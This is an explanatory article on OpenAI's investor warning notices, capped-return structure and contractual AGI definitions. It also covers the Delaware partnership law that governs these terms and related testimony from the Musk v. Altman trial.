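# Investor Warnings and AGI Provisions in OpenAI's Operating Agreements

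## OpenAI LP, its investors and its mission documents

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence developer, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched it in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a profit-making limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit. The partnership could take money from private investors and give employees a financial stake. The paperwork for investors and employees started with what the announcement called "big purple boxes" (OpenAI, 2019), which warned that OpenAI's mission came before profit and that there might never be a profit. Some versions also advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

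OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most human work better than people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's contracts also included provisions on AGI. The nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had reached it, and that decision would have ended part of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its partnership structure with a more conventional one. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' interests.

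### From donations to private capital

OpenAI relied on donations for its first three years. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, includes the nonprofit's early tax returns. They show revenue of around $13 million in 2016 and around $33 million in 2017, mostly from contributions and grants. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) told the court that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated during this period that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. That is about 300 times the nonprofit's 2017 revenue.

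The $10 billion figure comes from a defendant explaining its own conduct, but OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2019, when it wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It also said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

The founders had tried to agree on a for-profit company before. In September 2017 Musk's wealth manager registered a Delaware public benefit corporation, but the plan failed when the founders quarreled over who would run it. Musk wrote in an email, now a trial exhibit, that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Brockman and Sutskever replied that this could leave one person in command of AGI. Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018. After he left, the board approved a structure that took in outside money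 and kept the nonprofit in control.

### General partners and limited partners

In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and is generally liable for its debts. Limited partners contribute money or work in return for an economic interest, a right to share in whatever the partnership pays out. They do not manage the business, and they can usually lose no more than they put in. Stockholders in an ordinary corporation can at least vote for its directors, whereas the limited partners of OpenAI LP held interests in a business controlled by a charity's board.

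Delaware law leaves most of the terms between partners to their written agreement, including when the general partner must pay money out, whose interests it must consider and how much a limited partner can receive. Investors in OpenAI LP therefore got almost all of their rights from that agreement.

The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019 as part of a deal to supply computing power. The other limited partners were employees. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees when OpenAI announced it, and the company wanted to offer them something close to startup equity.

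In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI told readers that "general partner" meant the nonprofit itself, but the legal arrangement had one more layer. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, identify the general partner as OpenAI GP LLC, a limited liability company whose only member was the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled that company, and through it the partnership. This control did not depend on owning most of the business. Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax return that it owned 50 percent or less.

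### The companies and their dates

Five entities matter for the notice and the AGI terms. OpenAI stated or admitted all the dates below in its April 2025 court filing.

| Entity | Formation in Delaware | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit) | December 8, 2015 | The charity whose board controlled the other companies |
| OpenAI GP LLC | September 19, 2018 | General partner of OpenAI LP, later manager of OpenAI Global, LLC |
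| OpenAI LP | September 19, 2018 | The partnership that raised private capital from 2019; became OpenAI OpCo, LLC on January 23, 2023 |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | December 28, 2022 | The later operating company in which Microsoft held its interest |
| Aestas, LLC | September 19, 2018 | The vehicle through which employees held their interests |

OpenAI LP was originally named SummerSafe, L.P., and existed for almost six months before the public heard of it. Aprill and colleagues, who relied on OpenAI's website in December 2023, describe OpenAI LP as still operating and as the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, with Microsoft holding 49 percent. But according to OpenAI's account in court, the partnership had become a limited liability company eleven months earlier.

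The court filing is the better source for the date, although in it OpenAI denied, without giving a reason, one of Musk's sentences about the conversion that closely resembles OpenAI's own version. The company agreement of Aestas (2023), dated April 10, 2023, supports the filing because it already names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the employer. The website had probably kept the old name.

The terms of that agreement also show that Aestas was designed for staff rather than outside investors. Members earned the right to keep their interests by staying, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly installments over the next three years. Aestas could require a member to withdraw once neither the member nor the member's family affiliates worked for OpenAI OpCo, LLC or a related company.

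### The capped return

OpenAI called its new arm a "capped-profit" company. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of its original investment. Anything above that maximum would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose a partner invests *I*, with returns capped at *m* times the investment, and would earn *R* without the cap. The partner receives the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*. If *R* exceeds *m* × *I*, the nonprofit receives the difference.

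OpenAI set *m* at 100 for the first round of investors, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investment earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned nothing, the investor would receive nothing.

Most businesses would never return 100 times an investment, so the nonprofit would have received money through this mechanism only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. OpenAI wrote that it expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. It negotiated the caps separately with each partner and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell. The caps were still in force in April 2025, when OpenAI described them to the court.

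### The Charter and the meaning of AGI

Two documents state the nonprofit's purpose. One is the certificate of incorporation it filed with Delaware. According to the original text, as OpenAI quoted it to the court, the corporation's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The text adds that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to open-source it where applicable. The Verge attributes a different purpose clause to the 2015 certificate, one that refers to AGI benefiting all of humanity and omits open-sourcing. The Verge's wording is probably a later amendment, because Aprill and colleagues, who cite the copy on file with California's attorney general, give nearly the same text as OpenAI did.

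The second document is the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI issued on April 9, 2018, five months before it formed the partnership. Its principles concern broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety and technical leadership. The Charter is not legally a founding document, but it mattered to investors because OpenAI wrote it into their contracts. Under the notice, the Charter, rather than the certificate, takes precedence over profit.

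OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a competitive race that would crowd out safety. In 2019, it said that such a merger could reduce or eliminate payouts to investors.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition is based on what a system can do in the economy, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do. It doesn't list occupations, give a figure for "most", or include a test for whether a system outperforms people or only matches them, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

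OpenAI used the same definition, in the singular, in its 2019 contract with Microsoft, where more money was at stake. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording had changed slightly by 2025, when OpenAI's court filing described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can also outperform them at most economically valuable work.

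### The contracts and how much of them is public

The contract between the owners of a limited partnership is a limited partnership agreement, and the contract between the owners of a limited liability company is a limited liability company agreement, usually called an operating agreement. OpenAI used the terms loosely. In a passage that Aprill and colleagues quote, its website said that "the operating agreement of the for-profit" put the mission above all else and covered every investor and employee. "Operating agreement" is a convenient term for both kinds of contract here, because OpenAI carried the notice from the partnership's papers into the companies' papers with few changes.

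The Charter and the 2019 announcement are public, and Musk's lawsuit, which went to a jury in a California federal court in late April 2026, has added to the public record. One exhibit is the term sheet for OpenAI LP, a summary of the proposed deal that Altman emailed to Musk on August 31, 2018, less than three weeks before the partnership was formed. It is about four pages long, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026), and it already had a purple warning box at the top. Other exhibits include the 36-page Microsoft contract from 2019 and a list of facts that the two sides agreed not to dispute, which covers the timeline and the sums OpenAI raised.

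Only part of the Aestas agreement is public. The circulating copy includes the cover page, which carries the notice, then skips to the end of section 6.14 and continues with the rules on transferring interests and on vesting. The notice refers readers to section 6.4 "for additional details", but that section is missing from this copy.

The public knows OpenAI LP's agreement only through what OpenAI chose to quote or describe. In 2019, OpenAI reproduced the notice and a provision on the nonprofit's control, and it summarized the agreement's priorities in the nonprofit's tax returns. The 2019 notice cites section 6.4 of the limited partnership agreement of an "Operating Entity" and mentions "the Partnership" separately, so it seems to come from the documents of a second partnership, through which people held their stakes in the operating one. Similarly, OpenAI displayed the warning from OpenAI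 Global, LLC's operating agreement on its website but did not publish the rest of the contract.

The full OpenAI LP agreement is not among the exhibits The Verge had listed by May 1, 2026, but this is weak evidence that it remains private. The trial was still going on then, and the list also omits the Microsoft contract, which the court did release. Lawyers had also entered many documents into the record before the trial began. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for a single article on Microsoft's role.

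## What the notice to investors said, version by version

Four versions of the notice are public, at least in part. The earliest is from the term sheet Altman sent to Musk in August 2018. OpenAI displayed another in its March 2019 announcement and printed another on the cover of the Aestas agreement in April 2023. By December 2023, its website also showed the notice from OpenAI Global, LLC's operating agreement.

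In all four versions, the mission comes before profit, and OpenAI may spend its cash on research without owing investors anything for doing so. The versions differ on who owes the duty to the mission, and only two include the advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

| | OpenAI LP term sheet, August 31, 2018 | Box in the announcement, March 11, 2019 | Aestas, LLC, April 10, 2023 | OpenAI Global, LLC, by December 20, 2023 |
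|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | "We" | The general partner | The company (Aestas) | The company (OpenAI Global) |
| What comes before profit | OpenAI's principles and mission | The mission and the Charter's principles | The mission and the Charter's principles | The mission and the Charter's principles |
| Who need not make a profit | "We" | The general partner | The company | The company |
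| Whose cash may go into research | "Our cash flow" | The Operating Entity's or the Partnership's | OpenAI Global's or Aestas's | OpenAI Global's |
| Section cited | None quoted | 6.4 of the Operating Entity's limited partnership agreement | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Warning of high risk and lost capital | Yes | No | Not in the notice itself | Yes |
| Donation line and remark about money after AGI | Yes | No | No | Yes |

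The term sheet's wording comes from The Verge, which quotes it at length in its list of trial exhibits. OpenAI published the 2019 box as an image, and Aprill and colleagues give its full text in a footnote.

### The 2018 term sheet

Altman asked Musk for feedback on the term sheet, which summarized OpenAI LP's fundraising, planned revenue and possible ways to commercialize its technology. According to The Verge, a purple box at the top was marked "Important warning". Its first lines, set between asterisks, said that OpenAI LP was a high-risk investment and that investors could lose their capital contribution and see no return. The next line said they should view any investment in the spirit of a donation and understand that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

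The mission-first clause in the term sheet is written in the first person and gives "our duty to these principles and the advancement of our mission" precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The partnership did not exist yet, so "our" probably meant OpenAI as a whole. Distinguishing the nonprofit from the companies under it was less necessary in a short summary for possible investors than in a contract.

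The term sheet also covered fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. The duties of the nonprofit's directors would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit" and not to the limited partners. None of the three later notices includes this sentence from the term sheet.

OpenAI expected only a few investors to read the document. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who was on the nonprofit's board by March 2019, told Musk that the first round would probably be mostly Reid Hoffman's money, perhaps with some from corporate investors. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described its investors as "mission-aligned, impact-focused, helpful". The comparison with a donation would have seemed less strange to a charitable foundation such as Hoffman's than to a pension fund.

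### Who owed the duty to the mission

Under the 2019 boxed notice, the general partner's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner was "under no obligation to do so".

In the text around the box, OpenAI wrote that all investors and employees signed agreements that "OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter always comes first", even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. That sentence assigns the obligation to the partnership, whereas the box assigns it to the general partner. The box is more reliable because it reproduces the wording that people signed.

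This difference matters because the general partner would have to choose between the mission and the investors. However, the duty's legal force depended on the rest of the agreement and on Delaware law.

Both 2023 notices instead put the duty on "the Company", without naming the party that made the company's decisions. A limited liability company has no general partner, so OpenAI had to change the term. But an LLC can have a manager, and OpenAI GP LLC managed OpenAI Global. The Aestas agreement also refers to a "Manager" in its later sections. OpenAI could have stayed closer to the 2019 meaning by putting the duty on the manager in both notices.

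The mission did not change between 2019 and 2023. In all three notices, it is to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Because developing AGI is part of the mission, OpenAI could put all of its available cash into research and argue that it was carrying out the mission, not just postponing a payment to its investors.

### Whose cash OpenAI could reinvest

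The 2019 notice allowed the general partner to put "any or all" of the cash flow into research and development or related expenses, "without any obligation to the Limited Partners". It set no end date for this reinvestment.

The cap on returns set the most that an investor could receive, and the reinvestment clause meant that there was no minimum. Suppose OpenAI LP had $1 billion left over at the end of a year and spent all of it on computing power. The limited partners would have received nothing that year, even if they were far below their caps. They would have had to hope that the computing power earned more later and that the general partner then chose to pay some of it out.

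The 2019 box covers the cash of two entities, the "Operating Entity" and "the Partnership". This makes sense if the same general partner ran both, since it could then hold back money in either. OpenAI seems to have adapted the sentence for the Aestas agreement by replacing "General Partner" with "Company", "Operating Entity" with "OpenAI Global" and "Limited Partners" with "Members".

The Aestas notice oddly leaves Aestas free to reinvest OpenAI Global's cash flow, although Aestas was a vehicle for employees' interests and did not manage OpenAI Global. The notice was probably meant to tell employees that the operating business could keep its cash and that Aestas might then have nothing to pass on to them. OpenAI Global's own notice does not have this problem because it covers only that company's cash.

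All three of the later notices refer readers to a section 6.4. In 2019 that section was in the Operating Entity's agreement, so an investor who wanted the details would probably have had to obtain a second contract. The 2023 notices cite "Section 6.4" without naming another agreement, so they presumably refer to their own contracts. The repeated number suggests that OpenAI kept the same basic template when it moved from partnerships to limited liability companies.

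### When the donation line first appeared

The donation line and the remark about money after AGI date back to at least August 31, 2018, when Altman sent the term sheet. Neither is in the 2019 box. Aprill and colleagues attribute both to OpenAI Global's operating agreement, citing OpenAI's structure page, which they last visited on December 20, 2023. The attribution is correct, but the wording is more than four years older than OpenAI Global. Their article came out in January 2024, more than two years before the term sheet appeared among the trial exhibits.

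It is less clear whether anyone signed an OpenAI LP agreement that included the donation line. A term sheet is only a proposal, and lawyers often change the wording before the parties sign. But OpenAI wrote in 2019 that its paperwork started with "big purple boxes like this", so the box it displayed may have been one of several examples.

The donation line appears in the papers for OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global, which were operating businesses, but not in the 2019 box or the Aestas notice, which both seem to come from vehicles that held stakes in an operating business. If OpenAI followed this pattern in 2019, the operating partnership's agreement would have included the donation line, and the announcement would have shown the notice from a different contract.

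OpenAI might also have had a practical reason to leave the line out of the Aestas agreement. Its staff mostly earned their interests by working, so a warning about losing capital contributions would have been less relevant to them.

But this is a guess based on four documents. OpenAI could also have dropped the line after 2018 and brought it back for OpenAI Global. The public record supports only the claim that OpenAI proposed the line for OpenAI LP in 2018 and was using it for OpenAI Global by 2023. Quoting it as part of the agreement that OpenAI LP's investors signed in 2019 goes beyond the evidence.

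Just before the announcement, on March 6, 2019, Altman wrote to Musk that all the investors were clear that "they should never expect a profit", according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. This is close in spirit to the donation line, but Altman could also have been summarizing the clause about never making a profit, so the email does not settle the question. His wording also overstated that clause, since the 2019 notice said the partnership "may never" make a profit, and OpenAI had agreed to let its first investors earn up to 100 times their money.

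OpenAI still had the warning on its website when reports emerged that it wanted to become a more conventional profit-seeking company. heise online's *Investments are donations* described the text as black and pink. The headline is stronger than the warning, since OpenAI only advised people to view an investment in the spirit of a donation. Unlike donors, investors received an interest that could pay them money.

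### Ordinary warnings

Some of this language is common in private investments. Startups often fail, and people who sell stakes in them usually warn buyers that they could lose everything. Aprill and colleagues call the high-risk warning in OpenAI Global's agreement a "conventional disclaimer".

The Aestas cover page has more of this standard language in capital letters below the notice. Neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission nor any state or foreign regulator had approved or disapproved the agreement or the interests. Aestas had not registered the interests under the Securities Act of 1933, the main US law on offering investments to the public, and had no obligation to register them later. Holders could not sell or pledge the interests in the United States, or transfer them to a US person, unless they were registered or a legal opinion satisfied the company that registration was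 not required.

The rest of the Aestas agreement tightened these limits by requiring the company's consent for any transfer and barring transfers that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record. Private companies commonly control who can own their shares and try to stay below the number of holders at which they would have to publish regular financial reports. OpenAI employees risked holding an interest that was worth a lot on paper but hard to sell.

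The notice on the cover warns that OpenAI might never make a profit, but it does not mention that employees could lose their whole interest when they left. A departing member had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company and the other members over matters relating to Aestas. If the member did not sign, Aestas would cancel all of that member's units.

### Unusual warnings

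OpenAI warned investors that it "may never make a profit". The same is true of many young companies, but OpenAI had particular reason to say so in 2019, because it was developing technology and had decided not to focus on commercial products. It wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI", so an investor could read the warning as a fair description of its plan.

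The notice also warned investors that OpenAI had no obligation to try to make a profit. Investors normally accept that a business could fail despite its managers' efforts. OpenAI's investors also had to accept that its managers could turn down a way to make money for the sake of the mission. Aprill and colleagues call this warning unusual and the donation line even less common and more dramatic.

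The remark about money after AGI is stranger because it concerns what would happen if OpenAI succeeded. If machines did most work better than people, wages and prices might behave very differently, and nobody could be sure what a large payout would buy or whether people would need one. Yet investors, who could lose money if OpenAI failed, were most likely to approach the cap on their returns if it built machines that capable.

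Altman's email to Musk contains a similar idea. He wrote that he did not plan to take any equity because he wanted to be "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if it turned out that OpenAI was not going to build AGI and was "going to build something valuable" instead. He did not mention the future of money, but the exception fits the warning in the document he attached, since ownership would keep its usual value in a world without AGI.

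Zilis forwarded the email to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money. In a reply quoted by The Verge, he called the deal a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to claim that investors were not "very focused on ROI" (return on investment). Courthouse News reported that at the 2026 trial, Birchall recalled thinking it "wasn't realistic" for a for-profit to ask for donations.

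Birchall works for Musk, so his testimony at the trial deserves some caution. The 2018 email is stronger evidence because he wrote it years before the lawsuit. It suggests that a professional could read the warning and still expect OpenAI's investors to behave like any other investors.

### Musk's testimony about the term sheet

Musk testified about the four-page term sheet on April 30, 2026, his third day on the witness stand. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether he had read it when Altman sent it. "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," Musk replied, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026). The Verge's running feed from the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also reports him admitting that he "didn't read the whole document".

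Daily Sabah dates the term sheet to August 31, 2017, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The Verge dates the email to 2018 in two exhibit entries, and The Mendocino Voice also reports a 2018 term sheet. In August 2017 the founders were still arguing about a different company, which Musk wanted to control.

According to Courthouse News, the headline Musk remembered was the bolded line comparing investments to donations. If so, he read the most charitable-sounding sentence in the document and skipped the terms on revenue and fundraising. This partly supports his account, because he told the jury that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a charity, and the headline could have added to that impression. But the same headline was about investing in a limited partnership, so even a reader who stopped there would have learned that OpenAI planned to take money from investors.

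Savitt also confronted Musk with his sworn pretrial deposition, in which Musk had said several times that he did not think he had read the term sheet or looked at it closely. The Mendocino Voice reported that Savitt suggested the two accounts differed. The difference is small, but it affects how much importance to give the headline, because the donation line could not have reassured Musk in 2018 if he had not read it.

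Savitt then asked Musk to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he had objected to the planned changes. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that Musk raised his voice and repeated that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, and that Savitt told him this was not the question. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that Musk did not object when it created the partnership. It said that he turned down an offer of equity and, on the day of the announcement, asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".

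## How the agreement put the mission before returns

OpenAI warned investors in the notice that it might pass up profits, but the warning alone would not have stopped them from suing when it did. In Delaware, the general partner of a limited partnership normally owes investors duties of loyalty and care. If it gave away valuable technology, or held back a lucrative product for years of safety tests, investors could claim that it had sacrificed their interests to another cause. OpenAI dealt with this risk by contract, since Delaware lets partners change or remove these duties in their agreement. The agreement cannot, however, remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which still protects investors.

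### What a general partner owes by default

The duty of loyalty requires a general partner to run the business for the benefit of the partnership and its limited partners, and not to use its position to enrich itself or anyone else at their expense. The duty of care requires it to gather and weigh the relevant information before deciding. The manager of a limited liability company owes similar duties. Delaware's legislature confirmed this in 2013, after the state's Supreme Court had treated the question as open.

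These duties were a poor fit for OpenAI LP. The nonprofit owned the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, and wanted it to serve humanity rather than the limited partners. Under the default rules, the general partner could not have sold the nonprofit a license for less than it was worth unless the investors also gained from the deal.

The nonprofit's directors also had reason to worry that they might owe duties to investors. In *In re USACafes* (1991), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors of a corporate general partner could themselves owe duties to the limited partners. Hayden Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, quotes a sentence from the 2018 term sheet that seems to address this problem by stating that the directors owed duties only to the nonprofit.

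The default rules did not require OpenAI to pay out its profits every year. Under Delaware's partnership statute, a limited partner who has not withdrawn can claim a distribution only when the agreement provides for one. Judges usually let a general partner spend the business's cash on growth if it makes that decision honestly and on good information. Many technology companies go years without paying their owners anything.

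OpenAI therefore needed special terms mainly for decisions that it expected to leave investors worse off, such as publishing research that competitors could use.

### How partners can change the duties

Section 17-1101(d) of title 6 of the Delaware Code allows a limited partnership's agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate a partner's duties, including fiduciary duties. Section 18-1101(c) contains the same rule for LLCs. Both mattered because OpenAI moved from a partnership to LLCs around the start of 2023.

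In *Gotham Partners v. Hallwood Realty Partners* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court suggested that an agreement could restrict fiduciary duties but not abolish them. The legislature responded in 2004 by adding the word "eliminated" to the statutes, which allowed agreements to remove those duties entirely.

Under sections 17-1101(f) and 18-1101(e) of Delaware law, an agreement can leave a duty in place but excuse the general partner or manager from paying damages for breaching it. A judge could still order the general partner to stop the breach, but the investors could not recover any money.

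No agreement can eliminate the implied contractual covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise the law reads into every contract. The covenant bars a party from defeating the bargain through arbitrary or dishonest conduct that the written terms do not address. An agreement can excuse a party from damages for an honest breach of the covenant, but not for a breach in bad faith.

Delaware judges enforce a waiver of fiduciary duties only if its wording is plain. They also tend to read unclear terms against the general partner when investors did not help draft the agreement. OpenAI's employees could probably rely on this rule more easily than its investors, who negotiated their caps with OpenAI individually. Altman signed the 2023 version of the Aestas agreement on behalf of OpenAI GP LLC, which acted both as manager and as the members' attorney-in-fact. The members had apparently given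 OpenAI GP LLC the power to accept new terms for them.

### What the mission-first clause changed

The mission-first clause ranked the general partner's duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit when the two conflicted. The next sentence of the notice went further, stating that the general partner had no obligation to make a profit at all. If OpenAI turned down a profitable contract simply because its staff were busy, for example, investors could argue that the ranking did not apply because nothing in the mission required the refusal. They would still have to explain why the general partner had to pursue the profit.

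Neither sentence mentions fiduciary duties to investors. A judge could decide either that the general partner still owed the limited partners loyalty and care whenever the mission did not require otherwise, or that the duty to the mission had replaced those duties entirely.

Whether the duty of loyalty survived would matter most in a case of self-dealing. For example, if the people running the general partner made OpenAI LP buy computers at twice the market price from a company they owned, neither the mission nor the investors would benefit. The limited partners could sue for breach of the duty if it survived, but otherwise they would have to rely on another term in the contract or on the implied covenant. Because Delaware requires plain wording to remove the duty, the notice by itself favors the view that some of it survived, though other terms of the agreement could easily have changed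 this.

OpenAI's own descriptions do not settle the matter. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter, and the word "primary" leaves room for lesser obligations to investors. But the nonprofit reported in its tax returns, in a passage quoted by Aprill and colleagues, that its contracts with the partnership had to be on market terms or on terms "more favorable to the organization". This suggests that at least one term departed from the ordinary duty of loyalty, under which a general partner could not normally favor its owner in this way.

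Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have given the clause more weight. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and a law professor, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025. The campaign argued that, through the clause, OpenAI had "contractually modified its fiduciary duties" so that the operating company's duties matched the nonprofit's. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, wrote that the clause created "a legally binding obligation for the company's management".

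Both could be right, but both relied on the passage on OpenAI's website, and Not For Private Gain noted that the full operating agreement was not public. The passage also puts the duty on "the Company" rather than its manager. This difference may have mattered little in practice, because the nonprofit controlled the manager and the nonprofit's directors already had to pursue its charitable purpose.

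There is some evidence that the structure deterred investors. In a letter to California's attorney general that Obsolete obtained, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance. OpenAI was arguing for a new structure at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize this. The investors could also have been objecting to the nonprofit's control rather than the wording of the clause.

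OpenAI backed the clause with a voting rule. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors. OpenAI did not explain how the rule applied to Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was an investor while he sat on the board.

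### The cover notice and section 6.4

A statement on the cover of a contract does not automatically create a right or an obligation. Judges usually use introductory statements to help interpret the operative terms, which set out what each side must or may do. If an introductory statement conflicts with an operative term, the operative term prevails.

The notice could still have had some legal force of its own. Delaware law defines a partnership agreement broadly enough to include any agreement among the partners about the partnership's affairs. Although the notice's opening line, on why the partnership existed, reads like an introduction, the line that left the general partner "free to re-invest" cash reads like a permission, and a judge might well enforce it even if it appeared on no other page.

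In its tax return for 2020, OpenAI's nonprofit said the notice was on "the cover sheet of the partnership agreement". The quotation there includes the donation line, so OpenAI LP's agreement contained that advice, something the 2018 term sheet could not prove. The return does not date the cover sheet, and the first investors may have signed an earlier version in 2019. But the quoted notice refers only to the partnership's cash, with no separate "Operating Entity", which supports the idea that the box OpenAI displayed in 2019 came from a different contract.

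The best public evidence that the agreement had a binding term of this kind is OpenAI's tax return for 2021. In it, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had required the partnership to have terms giving "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". "Exempt purposes" are the charitable purposes that justify the nonprofit's tax exemption. OpenAI had an interest in describing its safeguards favorably to the tax authority, but an officer signs such a return under penalty of perjury, so the agreement very likely had such terms.

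The notice refers readers to section 6.4 for details, but that section is not public for the partnership, OpenAI Global or Aestas. The public pages of the Aestas agreement show that section 4 divided up profits, section 5 covered distributions, and section 6 included rules on members' use of information and on their families' interests. Section 6.4 therefore probably dealt with the manager's freedom to run the business rather than the formula for sharing out cash. Lawyers often use such a section to say whose interests a manager may consider and which duties it does not owe. That reading would fit the notice, but it is only a guess.

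The degree of discretion in section 6.4 would be important. Elsewhere in the Aestas agreement, the drafters used several standards:

- Aestas could grant or refuse a member's request to withdraw in its "sole and absolute discretion".
- It had to use "reasonable discretion", after consulting lawyers, before forcing out a member whose presence would create serious legal burdens.
- It had to decide "in good faith" that keeping a member would seriously harm the company before removing the member on that ground.

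If section 6.4 gave the manager sole discretion over reinvestment, judges would have little reason to examine the merits of its choice. A reasonableness standard would let them ask whether the reinvestment made sense.

The missing section could also contain exceptions. Partners usually owe tax on their share of a partnership's profits even when they receive no cash, so many agreements require the partnership to pay them enough to cover the tax. Such an exception would have given OpenAI's investors a small but firm right to payment, despite the notice's broad language.

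### What the implied covenant still protects

When a contract does not address a situation, a judge can use the implied covenant to add a term that both parties would have accepted if they had considered it when they signed. Judges do this cautiously, and they do not use the covenant to repair a deal that turned out badly for one party.

*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how little an investor may get from the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Two retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton owned shares that the firm could buy back at book value, an accounting figure, once they had been retired for two years. Booz Allen bought back the shares shortly before it sold its government business for $2.54 billion, so the retirees missed a much higher payment. The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two to uphold the dismissal of their claims. The majority reasoned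 that the contract allowed Booz Allen to buy the shares when it did and that the retirees had not bargained for part of the proceeds of a later sale.

An investor who objected to OpenAI reinvesting its cash would face the same difficulty. The notice addresses reinvestment directly, so the investor could hardly argue that the parties forgot about it. The dissenters in *Nemec* thought the retirees deserved a chance to prove their case, but their argument also depended on the contract not clearly covering the situation.

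A general partner can protect itself further by relying on expert advice. In *Boardwalk v. Bandera* (2022), the general partner of a natural gas pipeline business had bought out its public investors, which it could do only after receiving a certain legal opinion. The trial judge found that the lawyers had contrived the opinion and awarded the investors about $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the agreement conclusively presumed good faith when the general partner relied on professional advice, and the general partner had consulted a second law firm about whether it could accept the opinion. The court sent the case back for the remaining claims.

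If OpenAI's agreement contained a similar presumption, the general partner could have asked outside experts whether a project served the mission and relied on their answer. Investors would have found it very hard to win damages, even if they could show that the answer was wrong. The public does not know whether the agreement contained such a presumption.

Investors fare better in court when a general partner uses deception to obtain protection under the contract. The partnership agreement in *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017) eliminated fiduciary duties. It let the general partner protect a merger with a related company from challenge by getting approval from an independent committee or from unaffiliated investors. An investor alleged that a committee member had served on an affiliated company's board and that the general partner had misled investors before their vote. The Delaware Supreme Court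 allowed the case to continue because the right to seek approval carried an implied promise not to obtain it by misleading people or using a conflicted committee. The general partner won after a trial in 2021, and the investor received no money.

OpenAI's voting rule could have raised the same issue. Suppose the agreement itself contained the rule, and the board voted to refuse a payout and spend the cash on a supplier in which one director secretly held a stake. Investors could accept that the board was free to reinvest and still argue that it had promised them a vote free of such conflicts.

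### A $10 million investment in three situations

Under the 100-times cap, an investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion. The actual formula for sharing distributions is not public, so this example uses a simple assumption: the investor receives 1 percent of all distributions until reaching the cap, after which that 1 percent goes to the nonprofit.

| What the general partner does | Investor's payout | Nonprofit's share of the investor's 1 percent |
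|---|---|---|
| Distributes $2 billion of cash | $20 million | $0 |
| Spends the same $2 billion on research | $0 | $0 |
| Distributes $150 billion in total over many years | $1 billion | $500 million |

If the general partner distributes the $2 billion, the investor doubles its money and can still receive another $980 million. If the general partner spends the cash on research instead, the investor gets nothing that year but keeps its interest and can still receive the full $1 billion allowed under the cap. The research may make that interest more valuable.

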